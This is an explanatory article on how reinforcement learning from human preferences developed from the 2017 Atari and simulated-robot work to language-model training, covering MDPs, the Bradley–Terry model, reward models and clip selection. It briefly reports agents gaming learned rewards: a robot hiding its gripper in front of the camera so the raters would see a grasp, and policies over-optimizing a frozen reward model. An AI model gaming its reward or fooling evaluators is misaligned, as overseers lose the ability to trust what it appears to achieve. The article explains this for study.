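# How reinforcement learning from human preferences changed between Atari games and language models

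## Sequential decisions, one-step decisions and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a computer system on people's judgments of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. Typically a person compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. Engineers fit a model to many such choices, and the system learns from the rewards this model gives it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Within about five years it had become the standard way to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant.

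The two uses look similar partly because they share terminology. An Atari agent takes thousands of actions in a game that responds to them. A chat model, in the standard set-up, writes one answer, gets one score and moves on to an unrelated prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the language-model version, concludes that it owes a lot to reinforcement learning but is "very distinct" from the traditional kind in practice. It is hard to see how much they differ, and in what ways, without the general problem that both versions come from.

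### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning involves an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot set at will. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. In modern work the policy is a neural network. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes one after another.

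The standard formal model of this situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function describes the environment dynamics, meaning how the next state depends on the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not affect what comes next.

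Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\times\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\times\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\times\cdots$$

The agent controls only the $\pi$ factors in that product. The $P$ factors belong to the environment, and usually the agent does not know them. Its goal is a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

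$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. Behind the left door lie 3 coins and nothing else. Behind the right door lies 1 coin, in a room with two closed boxes, one holding 5 coins and the other empty. The robot may open one door and then, if there are boxes, one box. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the left door is worth 3. The right door followed by the full box is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. An agent that ranks the doors by what it picks up on the threshold goes left, and gets little more than half of what was available. (If $\gamma$ were below 0.4, left really would be the better door. The discount is part of the definition of the task.)

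A value function quantifies this kind of foresight. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return for an agent that takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Both depend on the policy, so we can't assess the robot's first decision without knowing how it will make the second. If the robot opens boxes at random, the right door is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2.5 = 3.25$. If it always opens the empty box, the right door is worth only 1, and going left is correct. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

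Most of the systems from 2017 onwards learn by policy gradient. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the policy network and $J(\theta)$ for its expected return. Leaving discounting aside,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

In words, the algorithm runs the policy, then shifts the weights so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. $P$ does not appear inside the sum because the dynamics do not depend on $\theta$. The agent therefore needs an environment to act in, but does not need a model of its dynamics.

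The agent has to explore, which means giving up some reward now to try behaviour that might turn out better. Otherwise, a robot that enters the right-hand room once, opens the empty box and collects 1 coin may always go left afterwards. A crude way to explore is to act at random a small fraction of the time. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example of a hard case, where rewards are so rare that an agent pressing buttons at random hardly ever receives one.

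### Contextual bandits, and two meanings of "one-step"

A contextual bandit is a simplified version of the sequential problem. The agent sees a context $x$, takes a single action $a$ and receives a reward $r(x, a)$, and its action has no influence on the next context. A news site choosing which headline to show each visitor is close to this. The objective is $\mathbb{E}[r(x,a)]$, with no transition function and no discount. If the corridor problem is treated as a bandit, the best action is to take the left door, because it gives 3 rather than 1 and the boxes are no longer part of the problem.

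Language-model training usually resembles a bandit problem. In Lambert's account, the context is a prompt drawn from a dataset, the action is the entire completion, and the completion does not determine the next prompt. He puts the single reward per response and the "single-step structure" under one heading. This is convenient, but the number of actions in an episode is separate from how often rewards arrive. Chess gives one reward, at the end of the game, but it is not a bandit problem because a game has dozens of moves. The news site is still solving a bandit problem, although it collects rewards all day.

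A 300-token answer can be treated as 300 decisions or as one, and Kaufmann and colleagues compare the two descriptions. In the token-level view, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition function deterministically appends that token to the text. In the response-level, or bandit, view, the whole answer is one action. The reward arrives once, at the end, in both views, and under some conditions they lead to the same training update. A single final score therefore does not make a task one-step. The bandit view suits a chat answer because nothing outside the model reacts while it is writing. It stops fitting if the model interacts with a web browser or a person during the episode, even if the score still comes only at the end.

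### Why people compare

All of this assumes a reward function, which many tasks don't have. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensors, and a simple formula is likely to reward something other than what its designer wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but not if the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Judging a performance is easier than producing it, and Zhang and colleagues compare the human's role to that of a sports coach, who gives athletes useful feedback without being able to match their performance.

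The person could give the judgment as a score, but scores drift. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves and so praise the same behaviour less, though they had not tested this. Zhang and colleagues report an experiment in which the human's button presses served directly as the reward, and the learned policies got worse when the human was inconsistent. Choosing between two clips doesn't require a scale that stays consistent over time. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that watching and comparing two stretches of behaviour may take more time and thought than reacting to one.

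To train on choices one needs a way back from choices to numbers. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. Give each option a score $s$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then the logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

When the two scores are equal, each option is equally likely to win. If $A$'s score is higher by 1, $A$ wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$. In RLHF the scores come from a neural network, the reward model,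 which can therefore also score behaviour that no person has compared.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so comparisons yield a scale without a zero point. The model also allows for noisy answers but not for circular ones. If people consistently prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. When the options are stretches of behaviour, the score can be the sum of the rewards for individual steps, and fitting the model then determines how credit is divided among the steps. Kaufmann and colleagues note that engineers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, and a model that predicts comparisons well can still produce a poor policy.

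### Four features to follow

Atari training and language-model training differ in four respects that are easy to confuse, and a method can change in one without changing in the other three.

Multi-step control means choosing actions whose value depends on later states and actions, as with the right-hand door. An environment can require this even if the learning algorithm doesn't look ahead. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, learned to predict a trainer's approval of each action and took the action with the highest prediction, without computing a discounted sum. They reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the button, as when someone praises the robot for opening the right-hand door because of what it leads to.

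When the dynamics are unknown, an agent can learn what its actions lead to only by acting. A simulated robot, for example, has to move its leg to learn where it will land. A language model doesn't have this problem, because appending a token to a text always produces the same text with that token added.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the main appeal of the bandit view is that it requires no exploration of the environment's dynamics. The model still has to explore possible answers, because a prompt has far more of them than the model will ever write, and it cannot learn that an answer is good if it never produces it. Knox and Stone found, however, that always taking the highest-rated action explored enough in their tasks, because a trainer who keeps punishing a bad action eventually pushes the agent into a different one. They noted an exception for good actions that the trainer doesn't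 know about.

The last feature is that the reward model changes with the policy. People can only compare behaviour the policy has already produced, and early in training that behaviour is clumsy. Suppose the robot had never entered the right-hand room when people made their choices. The reward model's scores for the two boxes are then guesses, and if the guess for the empty box is high, the policy will learn to open it. Fresh comparisons of the policy's current behaviour correct such errors. They also change the reward during training, whereas standard reinforcement learning theory assumes it is fixed. Kaufmann and colleagues report that ordinary algorithms still work with little or no modification.

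Freezing the reward model avoids the moving target and keeps the errors. A policy that trains long enough against a frozen model tends to find them, and its score goes on rising while its true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. The common defence in language models is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model from which training started. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$. Draw outcomes from $p$, ask of each how much more probable $p$ makes it than $q$ does, on a logarithmic scale, and take the average:

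$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Between a 90/10 coin and a fair one, it is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. In Lambert's formulation, the policy maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began. This protects against a faulty reward model by keeping the policy near behaviour the model can score reliably, but it also limits how far the policy can move to find better behaviour.

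### Learning from preferences before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. One of them, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, followed up in 2012 with *APRIL*, which was motivated by swarm robotics, where an expert can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the behaviour but can rank what the robots do. Their algorithm scored a whole trajectory by a weighted sum of the time it spent in each cluster of sensor and motor readings. With a fixed rule standing in for the expert, it needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started from an expert demonstration, on a simulated cancer treatment and on mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, instead used comparisons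 between pairs of short runs from the same starting state, in four small control tasks. On mountain car, 50 well-chosen queries were as effective as more than 500 random ones. The expert was again a program, and the learner had a simulator that could be started from any state. Christiano and colleagues later described the work of Akrour's group as limited to small discrete domains and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, with rewards linear in hand-coded features (though in APRIL a clustering algorithm produced the features). Knox and Stone did use human trainers, but in what Christiano and colleagues called much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired policy fairly quickly. An Atari agent, by contrast, needs thousands of hours of play to learn a good policy, far more than any trainer could watch.

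## The 2017 system for Atari and simulated robots

No trainer can watch all of an Atari agent's play, so Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of it. They fitted a reward model, which they called a "reward predictor", to those judgments and used it to score the rest. Using this method, they trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks without giving the agents the games' scores or the robots' reward functions. They then trained a few behaviours that had no ready-made reward function, including a backflip.

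### Three processes at once

The system has two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot. The reward model gives every time step a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it.
2. The system cuts short clips out of this play and sends them to a person in pairs. The person answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
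3. A supervised learning algorithm refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward for a given action can change while the policy is still learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards.

On Atari, the reward model takes the same input as the policy, the last four frames of the game at 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one number. For the robots, the reward model is a small network with two layers of 64 units that takes the robot's observation and action as input.

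At the start, the policy acts at random. On Atari, the system collects 500 comparisons of this random play and trains the reward model on them for 200 passes before the policy begins to learn. Without this step, the policy would learn from an untrained reward model and might develop bad behavior that later training doesn't correct. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons come from this first stage. After that, the system requests comparisons less often as training goes on.

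### From judgments of clips to a reward for each step

The reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, but people only judge whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by assuming that a clip's appeal is the sum of the rewards of its steps. A trajectory segment $\sigma$ is a run of observations and actions $(o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \dots$, and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the reward that the model gives to one step. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

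$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of the rewards in each clip as its score. If the rewards in one clip add up to 2 and those in the other to 1, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$. The sums are not discounted, so the model assumes the rater doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

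A clip's rewards could sum to 2 because each of its 25 steps is worth 0.08, or because one step is worth 2 and the other 24 are worth nothing. The network can learn to distinguish these cases from thousands of comparisons, though not from one, because the same kind of moment appears in many different clips. If people consistently prefer Breakout clips in which a block breaks to clips in which none does, whatever else happens in them, the network predicts their choices best by assigning the reward to the moment the block breaks.

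The formula also assumes that people almost never make a mistake when one clip is much better. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which turns the prediction into

$$0.9 \times \hat P + 0.1 \times 0.5.$$

In the example, 0.73 becomes 0.71. The correction keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, so it matters more at the extremes. If the sums differ by 10 and the rater mistakenly picks the worse clip, the loss for that answer, $-\log \hat P$, is about 10 under the plain formula and about 3 with the correction. A single mistake therefore affects the reward model much less.

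The system counts a tie as half a win for each clip and discards "can't tell" answers. It trains three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, then normalizes their outputs and averages them. It also uses disagreement among the three models to help choose which clips to show people. Comparisons can't determine the zero point of the rewards, so the system shifts the rewards to an average of zero. It also rescales them to a fixed spread, because reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards.

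### Planning past the end of the clip

The raters watched very short clips and the policy had to look further ahead, as the settings for the two groups of tasks show.

| | Atari games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 25 steps (1.7 seconds) | 15 to 60 steps (1.5 seconds) |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 100 steps | 200 steps |
| Learning algorithm | A2C | TRPO |
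| Human comparisons | 5,500 | 700 |

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb for how far ahead a discounted sum reaches. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes a discount as dropping the effects of an action that come much later than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. On Atari, where $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 100 steps, or just under seven seconds of play, the length of four clips. The rewards at successive steps have weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$, and the share of the total weight beyond the first 25 steps, the length of one clip, is $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%. For the robots, the share beyond one clip is between 74% and 93%. Most of the weight in the policy's objective was therefore on rewards further ahead than a rater could see in a single clip.

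The raters' instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it, not how the agent had got into its situation. An agent therefore earned no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, raters were to treat the clip as average play.

The corridor with two doors shows why such short-sighted judgments can be enough. Suppose each clip shows one action. A rater prefers the robot picking up 3 coins behind the left door to the robot picking up 1 coin behind the right door, and prefers the robot opening the box with 5 coins to either. The rater can make these judgments without knowing that the right door leads to the boxes. If the reward model recovers the values 3, 1 and 5, the learning algorithm can still work out, with $\gamma = 0.9$, that the right door and the full box are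 together worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$.

On Atari, the algorithm that did this was advantage actor-critic, or A2C, a synchronized version of a method that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced. The policy acts for five steps, a third of a second of play, and the algorithm then estimates how good the first of the five actions was:

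$$\hat A_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^4 \hat r_{t+4} + \gamma^5 V(s_{t+5}) - V(s_t).$$

Only five rewards from the reward model appear in the formula. Later rewards enter through $V$, a learned estimate of the value of a state. When good states follow a certain kind of position, the estimate for that position rises, and the estimates for earlier positions then rise in turn. A paddle movement in Breakout can therefore get credit for a block that breaks two seconds later, even if no rater saw both in one clip.

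This is the reverse of Knox and Stone's TAMER, where the trainer judged the long-term consequences. Combining the two arrangements can count future rewards twice. Suppose the full box in the corridor holds 2 coins instead of 5. The right door is now worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, less than the left door's 3. A rater who knows about the box might judge the step through the right door by everything it leads to, and the reward model would learn a reward of 2.8 for that step. The learning algorithm then adds the box a second time, gets $2.8 + 1.8 = 4.6$, and sends the robot right, even though the rater correctly ranked the left door higher.

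People do seem to judge in something like this way when they are free to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a fast car. In one it is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The summed reward favours the car that is about to crash, because the scrape costs something and the crash lies outside the clip. Knox and colleagues suspected that most people would prefer the escape, and proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones:

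$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value functions of an optimal policy. They collected human preferences in a grid world, a simple task on a board of squares. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies.

This doesn't show that the 2017 contractors judged by regret, since their instructions pushed them towards summed reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tested how much training and question wording can change the way people judge. People trained to judge by either summed reward or regret followed that rule closely. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some settings. In a follow-up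 where people had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to follow one of the two rules at all, perhaps because of fatigue. The 2017 contractors got written instructions and worked through hundreds or thousands of pairs, so they probably leaned towards summed reward without following it strictly.

Raters who judge only what is visible can be fooled. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

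### Rules that the agent had to discover

The agents weren't given the rules of their environments and learned what their actions did by taking them. An Atari emulator or the physics simulator MuJoCo computed each next state. A2C ran 16 copies of a game in parallel, so that each update drew on many different situations. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one so that a single bad update can't ruin it. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) had already used it to teach simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. Neither algorithm builds a model of the environment's dynamics. The reward model doesn't contain one either, because it scores the present moment and doesn't predict what comes next.

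The dynamics also affected what people had to compare. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli could start both runs in a pair from the same state. Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could do this, because a real robot can't jump into an arbitrary state and a random setting of its joints is rarely one it would reach by itself. Their clips almost never started from the same state. If one clip shows a robot in mid-fall and the other shows a robot in full stride, part of the difference is due to luck or much earlier actions. Raters were told to ignore how the agent got into its situation partly to help with this, but they can't easily separate good actions from a good starting position.

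Standard versions of these environments contain hints about the task. In the usual set-up an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies. An agent that collects positive rewards for as long as an episode lasts will learn to stay upright, even if no human has ever told it that falling is bad. To make sure that the human comparisons were the agents' only guidance, Christiano and colleagues took such hints out:

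- For the robots, they replaced the early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn this penalty like any other part of the reward.
- On Atari, the game still restarted after the player died, but the agent got no signal that it had. From its point of view there was one endless episode.
- They covered the score display of all seven games with a black patch, since a reward model could otherwise have learned to read the score. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

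*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also removed the usual penalty on large torques from the robot tasks, because raters can't see torques in a video and so could not have expressed a preference about them.

Removing the episode endings also kept a constant shift in the reward from changing which behaviour was best. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't rule out such a shift, because it changes both clips' totals by the same amount. In the corridor with 5 coins in the box, subtracting 3 from every reward turns the values 3, 1 and 5 into 0, −2 and 2. Raters' answers can't be used to detect the shift, but the left door is now worth 0 and the right door $-2 + 0.9 \times 2 = -0.2$, so the left door has become the better choice. This happens because the path through the right door is one step longer and each step now earns 3 less. If the task went on forever, every path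 would lose the same total and the ranking would stay the same. Knox and colleagues later proved more generally that when paths of different lengths are possible from a state, even unlimited comparisons based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour.

The human raters knew what the task was. Each contractor got a description of one or two sentences and a short guide, and those rating Atari clips were told to play the game for five minutes first. Some of the guides were detailed. In the Reacher task, where a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a target, raters were told to rank a clip in which the tip was near for a while and then far below one in which it stayed at a middle distance throughout. A summed reward can express this only if the penalty grows faster than the distance. With a squared penalty, for example, one step at distance 0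 and one at distance 2 give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 give a total of 2. The instructions therefore contained part of the shape of a reward function that nobody had written down.

### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues scored the agents by each task's true reward, which the agents had no access to. They compared these agents with ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and with ones trained by the same preference-based system using "synthetic" labels from a program instead of a human. The program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so its labels contained no mistakes.

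On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the system did slightly better than with the true reward. This may be because the learned reward also gave some credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which made it more helpful during training. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues added that small changes in the scale of the rewards, or in how strongly random actions were encouraged, might also explain the result.

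Depending on the task, labels from people ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. The exception was the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to run and human labels were clearly better. Raters had instructions to prefer an upright robot above everything else, which turned out to be a useful hint about how to learn to run. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. The human result for each task comes from a single run, and for two of the eight tasks one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of a contractor.

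The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the system matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it got near that level with synthetic labels, but more slowly. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout it never did, although the agents still learned a good deal: they often passed the first level of SpaceInvaders, and scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. With 5,500 labels from people, most games came out similar to or slightly worse than with the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as with 40% fewer. (On Enduro, people's labels did better than the true score.)

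Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, and the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Synthetic labels worked on the same game with clips of the same length, so the problem was probably the human judgments. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. For Atari in general, they also mentioned disagreements between contractors and the uneven rate of labelling.

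*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) kept the 25-step clips and the same instructions but first trained the policy to imitate a human player. On Qbert, an agent trained this way did better with 1,100 labels than an agent without demonstrations did with 6,800. These labels were synthetic, so the result shows that demonstrations help on Qbert but not whether the clips had confused people.

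DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), was more negative about the 2017 results than the paper was. It said the system failed to work at all in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". For Breakout, this is hard to reconcile with the paper's scores, at least for synthetic labels.

The backflip was closer to the method's real purpose, because there was no existing reward to recover. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called the Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. To keep going, it has to land ready to take off again, and a 1.5-second clip may well end before the next take-off. OpenAI reported that its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor depending on height and a few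 other quantities. The robot trained on it did flip, but much less elegantly. The researchers used another 800 comparisons to teach a different robot, the Half-Cheetah, to move forward while standing on one leg. They gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves, so the results don't show that an outsider could have done the same.

### How much of the play people saw

Christiano and colleagues wrote that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. For Atari the claim holds. A comparison involves two clips of 25 steps, and a full run lasted 50 million steps, so people saw at most

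$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%$$

of the play. That is one choice for about every ten minutes of a game that ran, at normal speed, for more than 900 hours.

For the backflip, people saw slightly more than 1% of the robot's experience. OpenAI put that experience at about 70 simulated hours, and the 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips that people compared amount to 45 minutes, or 1.1%. The abstract on the conference's website and Leike and colleagues both give the share as about 0.1%. That figure doesn't fit the Atari settings, where 0.1% of the play would be only 1,000 comparisons.

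Raters took three to five seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Because the two costs were now so close, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels much further.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested whether clips were necessary. On the robot tasks, replacing each clip with a single frame while keeping the number of synthetic labels at 700 made a large difference to performance. The paper reports that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Each comparison of longer clips improved the reward model more, but the improvement per frame was smaller. Cutting clips below one or two seconds saved people hardly any time, because even a very short clip took some time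 to understand. In Atari, longer clips were also often easier to judge because they gave more context.

Showing people movement has a further advantage when the task is to control a robot. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that when a robot's body is very unlike a human one, it is hard to tell whether a particular action in a particular state is good, and easier to judge the outcome of a stretch of behaviour. That can't explain the single-frame result, because the labels in that test came from a program that knew the true reward. Even with those error-free labels, a clip was more useful than a frame for training the reward model.

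Christiano and colleagues also found that the simulated robots did much worse when they trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward than when it learned only which of two clips was better. They attributed this to the size of the rewards, which varied so much that the exact totals were hard to fit. On Atari, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither comparisons nor exact totals were consistently better.

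## Exploration and continuous feedback in Atari, 2017–2018

An agent that learns from comparisons needs two kinds of exploration. The agent has to reach the parts of the game where good outcomes occur, and the system has to find clips that give the reward model new information. The second depends on the first, because if the agent never leaves the first room of a game, every clip shows that room and people can't give feedback on the rest.

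### Reaching the reward

Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. Random play rarely completes this sequence because the chances of completing each part multiply. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that it earns about one reward every half a million steps. At that rate, roughly one 25-step clip in 20,000 would contain a reward. The 2017 system began each Atari run with 500 comparisons of random play, or 1,000 clips, so its raters would probably not have seen the player reach the key in any of them.

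Montezuma's Revenge was not among the seven games of 2017, and Christiano and colleagues relied on the ordinary randomness of their learning algorithms. One way to preserve that randomness is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping several actions probable. The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

With two actions, a policy's entropy is 0.69 if each action has a 50% chance and 0.06 if the chances are 99% and 1%. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept the usual entropy bonus. For the robots, the bonus was the only setting they changed in the learning algorithm, TRPO. TRPO normally explores enough because it changes the policy in small steps, but this can fail when the reward is changing too. A policy that has already settled on one way of moving when the reward model changes rarely tries the movements that now score higher.

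Random exploration helps little when progress takes a long run of correct actions. In the driving game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, and an agent steering at random seldom gets past one. Labels from a program that knew the game score didn't solve this. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, even if the car never got past. Rewarding intermediate steps like this is called reward shaping, and the agent trained on the human labels outperformed the one trained on the true score. Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman in DeepMind's announcement.

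The human labels probably made up for a weakness of the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues later trained a different algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), on synthetic Enduro labels without any demonstrations. It scored 1,600 with 6,800 labels, while they reported a score of 0 for the 2017 agent. The 2017 result with human labels also comes from a single run.

### Choosing clips by disagreement

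To pick informative clips, the 2017 system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. Each of its three reward models predicted how likely a rater was to prefer the first clip of each pair, and the system showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5 from all three models for another. Both sets average 0.5, but at least one model is badly wrong about the first pair, and a label helps to show which. For the second pair, every model predicts a toss-up, so a label will probably do little to improve them.

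Asking about the most uncertain clips didn't work very well. Christiano and colleagues got better results on some tasks when they chose pairs at random. They called their uncertainty method a crude approximation and said that ideally they would estimate how valuable the answer to each question would be. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and since the three models also slowed down training, they went back to one. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced the 2017 system independently, also had more success with random clips in early experiments. He wondered whether choosing the most uncertain clips produces too many labels for strange situations and too few for common ones.

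Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence for something close to this. They tested PEBBLE, a later preference-based system, on a simple task of crossing a plane to reach a goal. The clips with the most disagreement typically came from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels for such clips may improve the reward model on average, but they don't help with what the policy is currently learning. Choosing clips from the most recent play worked much better. On simulated walking tasks, taking even 20% of the clips from the full store of past play worsened the results. PEBBLE chooses clips from a large store of old play, so these results may explain less about the 2017 system, which used a different kind of learning algorithm.

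Later researchers also used disagreement between reward models to guide the agent's exploration. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) gave the agent a bonus for reaching states on which the models disagreed. The agent then produced the clips most worth asking about, and it needed less practice and fewer labels on robot manipulation tasks. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses a similar bonus. *UBP2* (2026) adds ensembles for the environment's dynamics and the value function so that the agent can plan its exploration.

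### When all the labels come first

In the full 2017 system, labels arrived throughout training, and the Atari reward model learned only from the latest 3,000, so judgments of early, clumsy play gradually dropped out. To test whether labeling throughout training mattered, Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start, about 5,000 per game on Atari.

The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

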